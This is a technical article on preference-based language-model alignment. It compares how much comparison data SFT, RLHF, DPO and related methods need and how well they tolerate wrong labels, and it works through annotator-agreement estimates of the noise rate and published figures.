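# How much preference data alignment methods need, and how well they tolerate wrong labels

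## The methods compared and what each learns from

Preference-based alignment is a family of methods for training a language model on judgements of its answers. After pretraining, a model has learned only to continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example of what later training has to change. The untuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush's name, followed by text about governors, senators and internet gambling law. Developers therefore train the model further on examples of good answers, comparisons between answers or some other signal of quality, until it responds as they and its users want.

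A comparison, or preference label, records that a judge found one response to a prompt better than another. Comparisons cost money, and many of them are wrong. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, whose training recipe became the standard. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors after a screening test, and these labellers agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time. When two labellers disagree, one of them is wrong by any single standard. The noise rate, ε, is the share of comparisons whose label points the wrong way. Anyone choosing a training method has to ask how many comparisons it needs and how much its performance drops as ε rises.

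### One prompt through each method

Take the prompt "Which planet is closest to the Sun?" and two responses, "Mercury" and "Venus". A labeller marks "Mercury" as better.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses only the good response, "Mercury", and ignores "Venus". It raises the probability that the model gives to each successive token (a word or piece of a word) of the good response. Its data are demonstrations, which somebody has to write or select. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) notes that people often find it easier to judge two answers than to write an expert one, which is a major reason for collecting comparisons. SFT still usually comes first, because the other methods work best from a model that already answers questions.

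Two-stage RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) uses both responses. It begins by fitting a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and a response and returns one number. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, links those numbers to the labels:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

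Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two responses, $r(x,y)$ is the hidden score of a response, and $\succ$ means that the labeller prefers the response on its left. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. A score gap of 2 gives an 88% chance that the labeller picks the better response, and a gap of 0.5 gives 62%. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it. The formula also allows for disagreement, since a labeller who follows it exactly will still pick the worse response 38% of the time when the gap is 0.5.

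Training minimises $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, averaged over the comparisons, where $y_w$ is the response labelled better and $y_l$ the one labelled worse. For the planet question, this raises the score of "Mercury" and lowers that of "Venus".

Reinforcement learning then trains the language model itself, which in this setting goes by the name of the policy: a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes high-scoring responses more likely. Labellers have no role at this stage. The policy can produce responses that no labeller ever saw, and the reward model has to score those too. Its scores become unreliable far from the data it learned from, so the training objective includes a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model,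 usually the SFT model:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

$\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts $x$ from a collection $\mathcal{D}$ and, in the reward term, over responses that the policy generates. $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, which is the policy's starting point. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's responses. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they become more different. The positive number $\beta$ sets how heavily the objective penalizes this difference, so a smaller $\beta$ lets the policy move further from the reference model to increase reward.

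Direct preference optimization (DPO) aims at the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues started from a known result: the policy that maximises the objective for a given reward $r$ is

$$\pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities for prompt $x$ add up to one. Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible response, which is far too expensive. Solving for the reward instead gives $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$. The Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains depends on the policy and the reference model alone. Define the margin as

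$$m=\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

that is, how much more the policy favours the response labelled better over the one labelled worse than the reference model does. (Some authors multiply by $\beta$ before they call it a margin.) The DPO loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log\sigma(\beta m)\big]$$

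with the average running over the comparisons in the dataset. It is the reward-model loss with $\beta m$ in place of the score gap. In its plain form DPO trains on a fixed set of comparisons and never samples a new response, so it is cheaper and simpler to run than reinforcement learning.

Other methods change the kind of feedback. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, trained on single responses marked desirable or undesirable, so "Mercury" and "Venus" become two separate records. Another option is to keep the comparisons but have an AI judge make them instead of a person. Lambert reports in the September 2026 version of his book that most of the popular datasets for DPO and related methods now come from a strong model that picks the winner. When a program can check the answer, neither a person nor an AI judge is necessary. *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly documented training recipe,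 introduced "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", which keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a checking function. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) notes that this removes both the reward-model stage and DPO's contrastive loss. A program can check the answer to the planet question but not whether a letter of condolence has the right tone, and comparisons remain the usual signal for qualities like tone.

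The table sets out what each method consumes. The InstructGPT sizes come from Ouyang and colleagues, those for Tülu 3 from Lambert.

| Method | What it trains on | Published example |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | A prompt and a good response | InstructGPT: about 13,000 prompts; Tülu 3: about 1 million examples |
| Two-stage RLHF | A prompt, two or more responses and their order; then prompts without labels | InstructGPT: 33,000 prompts with ranked responses, then 31,000 unlabelled prompts |
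| DPO | A prompt, two responses and which is better | Tülu 3: about 1 million pairs |
| Single-response rating | A prompt, one response and a good or bad mark | KTO: *n* comparisons split into 2*n* ratings |
| Automatic check | A prompt and a means of checking the answer | Tülu 3: about 10,000 prompts |

These counts are in different units. InstructGPT's labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and a ranking of four contains 6 comparisons while a ranking of nine contains 36. The 33,000 prompts therefore produced roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons. Those comparisons are far from independent. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled them together as separate data points, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they kept all the comparisons from each prompt together in training. Errors cluster too, because a labeller who mistakenly ranks the best of nine responses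 last produces eight wrong comparisons. Any claim about how much data a method needs should specify whether the data are counted in prompts, rankings or pairs.

### What one wrong label does

Suppose the labeller clicks the wrong button and the record has "Venus" as the better response. The comparison is then a flip, meaning that its preferred and rejected responses are swapped.

The flipped label doesn't affect SFT if the demonstrations come from elsewhere. But developers often use the preferred responses from a comparison dataset as demonstrations, and the flip then trains the model to imitate "Venus". The SFT loss doesn't directly lower the probability of "Mercury", but raising the probability of one response leaves less for the others.

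In two-stage RLHF, the flip raises the reward model's score for "Venus" and lowers its score for "Mercury". The policy learns only from these scores, and one flip among many thousands of comparisons may hardly change them. The danger is that wrong labels may teach the reward model to favour some feature of bad answers. Reinforcement learning will then steer the policy towards responses with that feature, including ones that no labeller has judged.

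DPO trains the policy directly on the labels, including the flipped ones. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the gradient of its loss raises the log-probability of the response labelled better and lowers that of the one labelled worse, with a weight of $\sigma(-\beta m)$ (and a constant factor $\beta$). The weight is large when the policy disagrees with the label. This weighting is useful, because Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without it, but it is harmful when labels are wrong. At the start of training $m$ is zero, and a correct and a flipped record both have a weight of 0.5. Once the policy has learned to favour "Mercury" to the point where $\beta m$ would be 2 under the correct label, the correct record has a weight of 0.12 and the flipped one 0.88, about seven times as much. The reward-model loss has the same form and weights records in the same way, and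 several noise-corrected losses begin by altering this weighting.

Lambert notes, however, that in practice DPO often lowers the probability of both responses, the rejected one by more. A flipped label may therefore make "Mercury" much less likely without making "Venus" any more likely, and the probability moves to a third answer that wasn't in the comparison.

A wrong rating mislabels only one response, but splitting a flipped comparison into two ratings produces two wrong ratings. A mistaken AI judge produces ordinary flipped comparisons. An automatic check makes mistakes because of flaws in its program, for instance when it rejects a correct answer for its formatting, and it repeats the mistake whenever the same case comes up.

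If the data contained many copies of the planet comparison, with a fifth of them flipped, SFT on the preferred responses would settle on saying "Venus" 20% of the time, because it reproduces the proportions in its data. A reward model would settle where $\sigma$ of the score gap equals 0.8, which is a gap of $\log 4$, or about 1.39, in favour of "Mercury". With $\beta$ at 0.1, the optimal policy for those scores multiplies the reference model's odds of "Mercury" over "Venus" by $4^{10}$, or about a million. DPO ends at the same policy, with $\beta m=\log 4$. Training on comparisons can therefore almost eliminate the answer that a minority of the labels favour.

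That arithmetic makes the comparison methods look more tolerant of wrong labels than they are. It assumes that labels are flipped at random and that the model fits the data exactly. Most real datasets contain each pair only once, so there are no correctly labelled copies to outweigh a flipped label. The model has to correct the error by generalising from similar pairs, but a large network can memorise the flipped label instead. Experiments are needed to measure how much less tolerant the methods are in practice.

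### Two separate questions

$Q(n,\varepsilon)$ is the quality of the model that a method produces from $n$ comparisons at noise rate $\varepsilon$. It can be measured, for example, by win rate, the share of test prompts on which a judge prefers the model's response to a baseline's. Sample efficiency is how fast $Q$ rises with $n$. Robustness to noise is how little $Q$ falls as $\varepsilon$ grows with $n$ fixed, and the size of that fall, $Q(n,0)-Q(n,\varepsilon)$, is called the degradation.

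How much preference data a method needs does not determine how well it tolerates wrong labels, or vice versa. SFT on independent demonstrations does not degrade when comparison labels are flipped, because it does not learn from comparisons. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, proved that two-stage RLHF and DPO reach equally good policies when data is unlimited and the models can represent the true reward and the best policy. They also constructed a task with limited data on which RLHF needs far fewer comparisons than DPO to recover a good reward. Their labels all follow the Bradley–Terry model, so the result does not show which method would lose more if a fifth of the labels were flipped.

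A hypothetical example shows why a buyer needs both curves. Suppose that with 10,000 comparisons, method P has a win rate of 60% on clean labels and 50% at a noise rate of 20%, while method R has 54% and 52%. If win rates fall linearly between those points, P is the better choice below a noise rate of 15% and R above it. With 5% of labels wrong, P would still be ahead by four points, even though R degrades less. The same issue arises when choosing labels, since 10,000 carefully checked comparisons may cost as much as 30,000 hasty ones. The better purchase depends on how the chosen method responds to $n$ and ε together.

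## Measuring and simulating wrong preference labels

To choose between a method that does better on clean labels and one that degrades less as wrong labels increase, one needs an estimate of ε, the rate of wrong labels in the dataset. Flipped comparisons look like any others, so estimating ε requires a second judgment of the same response pairs. It also requires stating what counts as a correct label, since a label can match an expert's view and contradict the typical user's.

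### Expert relabelling and repeated labels

The most direct approach is to have experts relabel a random sample and count how often they reject the original label. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), a project that trained models to summarise Reddit posts, checked its labellers' choices against those of the researchers. Leaving out cases where either side was indifferent, the two agreed on 73% of comparisons, give or take 3 points. If the researchers were always right, the noise rate would be 27%. But the researchers agreed with one another on only about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, so they made mistakes too. If labellers err at rate $\varepsilon$, experts err at rate $\varepsilon_E$, and the errors are independent, the probability $a$ that they agree is

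$$a=(1-\varepsilon)(1-\varepsilon_E)+\varepsilon\,\varepsilon_E,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \varepsilon=\frac{1-a-\varepsilon_E}{1-2\varepsilon_E}$$

With 73% agreement and experts who err 10% of the time, the noise rate ε is 21%. Treating the experts as infallible would overstate it at 27%. The researchers' agreement rose to about 95% on comparisons they had discussed, which suggests that a panel's judgment after discussion is a better standard than a single expert's label.

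Experts are expensive, and a second label from an ordinary annotator can serve instead. Two annotators who err independently at the same rate agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$a=(1-\varepsilon)^2+\varepsilon^2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \varepsilon=\tfrac12\big(1-\sqrt{2a-1}\big)$$

Agreement of 68% implies a noise rate ε of 20%. At that rate, both annotators are right on 64% of pairs, both are wrong on 4%, and they disagree on the remaining 32%. Treating the disagreement rate as the noise rate would overstate ε by 60%. By the same formula, the 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's labellers implies a noise rate of about 16%.

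If three annotators label the same pairs, they need not be equally good. Writing $a_{12}$ for the agreement between annotators 1 and 2, and so on,

$$1-2\varepsilon_1=\sqrt{\frac{(2a_{12}-1)(2a_{13}-1)}{2a_{23}-1}}$$

and the other two error rates follow in the same way. Agreement rates of 74%, 66% and 62% would mean that the three annotators err 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. Repeated labels also reduce the noise. If each annotator errs independently 20% of the time, the majority of three is wrong on 10.4% of pairs and the majority of five on 5.8%.

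### When agreement misleads

These formulas all assume that errors are independent and that every pair is equally hard. Annotators who share a weakness violate the first assumption. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found that the assertiveness of a response skewed how many factual errors annotators perceived in it. Suppose that confident wording leads every annotator to pick the wrong response on 10% of pairs, and that annotators err independently 10% of the time on the rest. The true noise rate is 19%, but two annotators agree on 84% of pairs, so the formula gives 9%. Extra labels from the same kind of annotator can't reveal the shared errors, but an expert who checks the facts can.

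Near-ties violate the second assumption. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) warned that its labelling questions had no unambiguous right answer, especially when the outputs were similar. Difficulty depends heavily on which responses a project pairs up. On MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that GPT-4 and human judges agreed about 70% of the time when the two models performed similarly and nearly 100% when they were far apart. If half the pairs in a dataset are obvious and annotators choose at random on the other half, they agree on 75% of pairs and the formula gives ε = 15%, but 25% of the labels are wrong when measured against any fixed ranking of the responses. Uneven difficulty always biases the estimate downwards. A dataset with four labels per pair can reveal this bias, because two-against-two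 splits would occur on 19% of pairs in this example but on only 9% if every pair carried the same 15% risk of error.

A third failure makes the estimate too high instead of too low. Suppose that 70% of annotators want short answers, 30% want long ones, and nobody misclicks. Two random annotators agree on 58% of pairs that differ only in length, so the formula gives a noise rate of 30% instead of zero.

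Disagreement of this kind is common. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained the individual annotations behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two datasets that had previously released only combined labels. Annotators preferred opposite responses on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting cases in which everyone's preference was slight. Three of the researchers then examined 50 disputed pairs from each dataset and recorded the causes, allowing several for one pair. Response length contributed to 38% of the disputes in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, format to 20% and 32%, and an ambiguous prompt to 20% and 22%. Errors in a response, which some annotators may miss or take less seriously than others, contributed to only 14% and 24%. The sample is small and the researchers agreed only moderately on the causes, but carelessness clearly doesn't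 explain most of the disagreement.

Having annotators label the same pairs twice helps separate mistakes from differences in taste. Let $s$ be the rate at which annotators agree with their own earlier label, $c$ the rate at which different annotators agree, and $d$ the share of pairs on which two people's settled preferences differ. If each label independently has a probability $\varepsilon$ of contradicting the annotator's settled preference, then $2s-1=(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ and $2c-1=(1-2\varepsilon)^2(1-2d)$. With 90% self-agreement and 68% agreement between people, $\varepsilon$ is only about 5%, and settled preferences differ on 27.5% of pairs. The second labelling has to come late enough that annotators don't remember the first.

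Some people have no settled preference to measure. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for cases where one annotator had scored nearly identical items on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, a dataset of rated conversations, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 cases. One annotator scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where annotators rate how harmful a prompt is, the less consistent annotators gave ratings about 13 points lower on average. Filtering out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. These ratings can't be converted into an ε for comparisons, but they show inconsistency that is biased in one direction, so it does not average out.

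Whether a dissenting label counts as noise depends on what the developer wants the model to do. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes the usual assumption that every label is a noisy sample of one stable preference, which enough labels will reveal. A developer who wants one model to suit the majority can treat minority labels as flipped, since they affect the training loss in the same way as mistakes. Better instructions and more careful annotators will reduce mistakes but not differences of taste, so developers should base the quality-control budget on the estimated rate of mistakes rather than the raw disagreement rate.

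### Published noise rates

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, collected noise rates from earlier work and concluded that 20–40% of the comparisons used in alignment are noisy.

| Source of the labels | Dataset | Reported noise rate |
|---|---|---|
| People | MT-Bench | 19–37% |
| AI judges | MT-Bench | 15–34% |
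| AI judges | Reddit TL;DR summaries | 22% |
| AI judges | Chatbot Arena | 22–36% |
| AI judges | Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues | about 28–30% |
| AI judges | Meta's helpfulness and safety data | about 41% |
| Reward models | Reddit TL;DR summaries | 21.3–27% |
| Reward models | Stanford Human Preferences | 26.3% |
| Reward models | WebGPT question answering | 34.8% |
| Reward models | Meta's helpfulness and safety data | 35.5–36.8% |

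The human figures of 19% and 37% appear to be disagreement rates, because human judges on MT-Bench agreed with each other 81% of the time without ties and 63% with them. The upper figure includes cases where one judge chose a winner and the other called a tie, which isn't a flip. If errors are independent, 81% agreement implies a noise rate of about 11%. GPT-4 agreed with the human judges 85% of the time without ties, which gives the 15% in the table. Correcting for the humans' own errors lowers GPT-4's rate to about 6%. Errors in human labels also distort any noise rate measured by checking a reward model against them. If those labels are wrong 20% of the time, a perfect reward model will appear to have a noise rate of 20%.

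More recent datasets report higher agreement, largely because their creators filtered the labels. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an NVIDIA dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons. Three to five annotators scored each pair from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The researchers kept the three scores that agreed most, discarded the pair if those still differed by more than two points, and then reported a weighted Cohen's κ of 0.89. Cohen's κ is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and the weighted version penalises large disagreements more. For the earlier *HelpSteer2* (2024), the κ for helpfulness scores rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after similar selection and additional human review. This kind of selection can produce high agreement even from random labels. If five annotators tossed coins, at least three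 would always match, and keeping those three would give perfect agreement.

*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) tested HelpSteer3's labels by hiding one annotator's vote and comparing it with the others, using only pairs where the others all favoured the same response. The hidden vote agreed 96.35% of the time when the others' preference was weak and 100% of the time when it was stronger. NVIDIA's filter would produce the 100% by itself. When the remaining votes average more than 1.5 points in one direction, at least one of them is a 2 or a 3, so any vote the other way would differ from it by at least three points and be filtered out. The audit shows that weak preferences are less reliable, but neither figure is the noise rate of the labels before filtering.

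*SocialArena* (2026), a test of social intelligence in language models, reports unfiltered agreement among three annotators who each chose one of four labels per item. All three agreed on 39.18% of items, two on 52.54%, and none on 8.29%. On average, two annotators therefore agreed 57% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. If wrong answers were spread evenly over the other three labels, each annotator would be wrong about 26% of the time, but with four labels only some of those errors would reverse a preference. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) cites an estimate that 25–30% of preference labels are wrong in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's widely used dialogue dataset.

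The most extreme figures come from robotics. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that human labels contradicted the programmed reward in 60% and 55% of comparisons on two versions of a simulated pen-handling task. Random clicking would give 50%, so a rate well above that suggests that people were judging the movements on something the programmed reward doesn't measure. The paper, however, treats the labels as exceptionally noisy.

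Agreement figures from MT-Bench, InstructGPT and the summarisation project suggest that roughly 10–25% of single human labels on ordinary requests are wrong. Shared errors and near-ties could push the true figure higher. A buyer can get a better estimate than this published range by paying for a second label on a few hundred pairs. With 500 pairs and 68% agreement, the noise rate ε would be between about 17% and 24%, allowing for sampling error alone.

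### Simulated annotators

Researchers cannot set an exact noise rate in a real dataset, so they treat a scoring function as the truth and corrupt the labels it produces. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark of this kind for simulated robots that learn to walk, press buttons and push objects. Its simulated annotator compares two clips of behaviour. It skips the question if neither clip earns enough reward and declares a tie if the rewards are close. Otherwise it picks a winner by the Bradley–Terry formula, optionally giving more weight to the end of each clip, and then flips its answer with a fixed probability. Lee and colleagues tested one imperfection at a time and measured the robot's reward as a fraction of what it earned when trained on the true reward. The two learning methods they tested performed fairly well with skipped questions and ties, but often poorly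 when 10% of answers were flipped or when the annotator followed the Bradley–Terry formula. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) still uses these five imperfections, but applies them all to every question.

Gao and colleagues considered skipping, ties and the emphasis on endings unrealistic for text. The objection to ties is the weakest of these, since both MT-Bench and MultiPref allow them. They used three simulated annotators instead, with $r^*$ denoting the score from a gold reward model, that is, a scoring model treated as the truth:

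- The random annotator flips each correct label with probability ε, however large the difference in quality.
- The stochastic annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\sigma\big((r^*(y_1)-r^*(y_2))/\gamma\big)$. A higher temperature $\gamma$ makes the choice more random, and most errors fall on pairs with similar scores.
- The Gaussian annotator adds normally distributed noise to each score and picks the response with the higher total. It stands in for a reward model that has learned the true scores imperfectly.

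Gao and colleagues set the noise rate by labelling 1,000 sampled pairs and raising $\gamma$, or the spread of the Gaussian noise, in steps of 0.01 until the target share of labels was wrong. On the summarisation data, 20% noise needed a $\gamma$ of 0.9. At a $\gamma$ of 1, the stochastic annotator follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and its noise rate would be slightly above 20% on summaries and slightly below 30% on dialogues. Standard training losses already allow for this much disagreement with the gold scores. The Gaussian annotator behaves almost identically to the stochastic one because the normal and logistic curves have nearly the same shape. The Gaussian annotator draws fresh noise for every response, whereas a real reward model tends to repeat its mistakes on similar content.

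Random flipping remains common in more recent work. *PLC-DPO* (2026) swaps the two responses in 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 30% of comparisons and gives every method the same corrupted data. Its main dataset, UltraFeedback, takes its labels from GPT-4's ratings, so even the 0% condition contains some errors. Flipping a random share $\eta$ of labels in a dataset with an initial noise rate of $\varepsilon_0$ produces a final noise rate of $\varepsilon_0+\eta-2\varepsilon_0\eta$. For example, if 20% of the labels are already wrong, flipping a random 30% of all labels raises the noise rate to 38%.

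A stated corruption rate may not be the share of preferences that were reversed. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) studies graded labels and moves each corrupted label one step up or down the scale. Because the scale includes zero, a one-step move can turn a slight preference into a tie but can't reverse it, so even 100% corruption reverses no preferences. The paper's harsher test replaces labels with arbitrary ones, fewer than half of which will reverse the original preference.

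### Win rate as the noise rate rises

Gao and colleagues used their simulated annotators to measure how much quality DPO loses at each noise rate on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and continuing helpful dialogues from Anthropic's data. For each task, they fine-tuned T5-Large (770 million parameters) as the starting policy and trained an 11-billion-parameter T5 model on human comparisons as the gold reward model. The starting policy generated eight responses to each prompt, which they grouped at random into four pairs. A simulated annotator labelled the pairs at noise rates from 5% to 50%. They trained the policy on the labelled pairs using DPO with $\beta=0.5$, then used the gold reward model to compare the trained policy's responses with the starting policy's on new prompts. They repeated each experiment 5 to 10 times with different random seeds.

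Below a noise rate of 30%, ten more points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at 45% noise, where the trained policy beat the starting policy more than half the time, but at 50% it made the policy slightly worse. The three kinds of noise lowered win rates by similar amounts at the same noise rate.

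Simple arithmetic explains much of this shape. At a noise rate of $\varepsilon$, correct labels outnumber wrong ones by $1-2\varepsilon$ of the total, which is 60% at 20% noise, 40% at 30%, 20% at 40% and zero at 50%. Adding 10 percentage points of noise therefore removes a third of that surplus when the noise rate starts at 20%, but all of it when the rate starts at 40%.

Gao and colleagues also tried to limit the damage from wrong labels with stronger regularisation. Raising $\beta$, which holds the policy closer to the reference model, did not help in general and sometimes reduced the win rate on summaries. Higher dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training, significantly reduced performance. Dropping low-confidence pairs helped when the wrong labels came from the stochastic and Gaussian annotators, but not when labels were flipped at random.

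The experiment is old by the field's standards, and it used a small model, a single alignment method and one kind of noise at a time. The same gold reward model provided the correct labels and scored the results, so the evaluation used the same standard as the training. The gold model also labeled one response as better in every pair, including near-ties on which people would have disagreed.

Later work supports the general shape of the curve, but the numbers vary by model and dataset. Im and Li proved, for a simplified model of training, that the error rate can stay near zero over a wide range of noise and then climbs almost linearly towards 50% as ε approaches 50%. They tested this by training three Llama 3 models with DPO and two related losses on Anthropic's datasets of statements about AI behaviour, flipping between 0% and 50% of the labels. They measured how often the trained models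 favoured the right response on held-out examples, which is an easier test than generating good responses. The decline in accuracy depended on how far apart the model's internal representations of the two kinds of example were. Accuracy began its near-linear decline at much lower noise rates on statements about a desire to remove safety precautions, which the models separated poorly, than on statements about a willingness to make acausal trades, which they separated well. The instruction-tuned 8-billion-parameter model separated the examples best and tolerated the most noise, while the 3-billion-parameter model did worst on both measures.

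Results from robotics also suggest that noise below 30% can do real harm. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* found that all its preference-based methods performed worse as injected noise approached 50%, in line with Gao and colleagues. In B-Pref, however, flipping just 10% of answers often caused poor results. The robot in B-Pref learns from its annotator's answers while it is still collecting new behaviour to ask about, so an early mistake may also affect later questions.

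## How many comparisons are needed and which ones to ask for

Deciding how many comparisons to order requires both an estimate of ε and a model of how error shrinks as labels accumulate. The usual model is logistic regression, a standard method for predicting outcomes with two possible values. It can be used to estimate how many extra comparisons random flips make necessary and to help identify the pairs most worth labelling.

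### Comparisons as logistic regression

Suppose that $d$ numbers, called features, describe each response to a prompt, and that the hidden score is a weighted sum of them, $r(x,y)=\theta\cdot\phi(x,y)$. Here $\phi$ is the list of features and $\theta$ the list of weights. The Bradley–Terry model then becomes

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma(\theta\cdot u),\qquad u=\phi(x,y_1)-\phi(x,y_2)$$

This is logistic regression with the feature difference $u$ as input and the label as outcome. Zhao and Jun (2026) treat reward modelling this way in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*. DPO takes the same form if the policy's log-probabilities are linear in the features, apart from a constant for each prompt, because $\beta m$ is then also a weighted sum of the entries of $u$.

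Only differences between responses carry information. If two answers are equally polite, a label on them reveals nothing about how much people value politeness. The Fisher information, which measures how precisely a set of labels pins down the weights, makes this exact:

$$H=\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i(1-p_i)\,u_iu_i^{\top}$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the first response in pair $i$ wins. The inverse of $H$ approximates the variance of the estimated weights. If most choices are nearly even, $p_i(1-p_i)$ is about 1/4, and the average squared error in a predicted score gap is about $4d/n$. With 1,000 features and 10,000 comparisons, the typical error is 0.63. That is enough to reverse many pairs with a true gap of 0.5 but very few with a gap of 2. Halving the error to 0.32 takes 40,000 comparisons.

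Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) proved in *Provably Robust DPO* that DPO's error also shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{d/n}$ when the policy has this linear form. Their guarantee requires the starting model's responses to vary in every feature, because no number of comparisons can reveal the weight of a feature that never varies.

The right value of $d$ for a real language model is hard to determine. Treating everything below the last layer as a fixed feature extractor would give 4,096 features for Llama 3.1 8B, but training usually changes the lower layers too, and many features matter little for the task. The formula is therefore more useful for ratios than for absolute numbers. A developer who wants an absolute number can train on a quarter, a half and all of a pilot dataset and extrapolate from the results.

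### The price of random flips

If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of labels flip at random, a response that would win with probability $p$ now wins with probability

$$\tilde p=(1-\varepsilon)p+\varepsilon(1-p)=(1-2\varepsilon)p+\varepsilon,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \tilde p-\tfrac12=(1-2\varepsilon)\big(p-\tfrac12\big)$$

Flipping each label with probability $\varepsilon$ multiplies a preference's distance from 50/50 by $1-2\varepsilon$. When the preference is close to 50/50, flips hardly change the sampling error in the observed share, which falls only with the square root of the number of labels. A learner therefore needs about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many labels to detect the weakened preference equally well.

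| Flip rate ε | Lean that remains | Labels needed, relative to clean ones | Clean labels that 10,000 noisy ones are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 1.2 times | 8,100 |
| 10% | 80% | 1.6 times | 6,400 |
| 20% | 60% | 2.8 times | 3,600 |
| 30% | 40% | 6.3 times | 1,600 |
| 40% | 20% | 25 times | 400 |

If 70% of careful annotators would choose the first response in a pair and 20% of labels are flipped, the observed share is $0.6\times0.7+0.2=62\%$, so the margin over an even split falls from 20 points to 12. Distinguishing the preference from an even split by two standard errors takes about 21 clean labels, or about 65 with the flips. That ratio is 3.1, slightly above the rule's 2.8, because 70% is already some way from an even split. For lopsided preferences, the rule's estimate is far too low. Estimating a 95% preference with the same precision takes about ten times as many labels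 when 20% are flipped.

The calculation assumes that every label has the same chance of flipping, independently of the others, and that the learner knows this chance. A learner that ignored the flips and used the 62% directly would underestimate the score gap as 0.49 instead of 0.85. It would still rank the two responses correctly, as it would at any flip rate below 50%. Chowdhury and colleagues also assume a known flip rate, though in practice they tune it on held-out data. For a DPO loss that corrects for the flips, they proved an upper bound on the error of order $\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{d/n}$, so guaranteeing the same error again takes $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as much data. This factor compares the amounts of data needed for the guarantee with and without flips, which may differ from the amounts needed in practice.

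Multiplying the number of labels by $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ gives a quick way to compare offers. In the earlier choice between 10,000 careful comparisons and 30,000 hasty ones at the same price, the careful set is worth 6,400 clean labels with 10% of its labels flipped. The hasty set is worth 7,500 with 25% flipped and 4,800 with 30% flipped. The two sets match when about 27% of the hasty labels are flipped.

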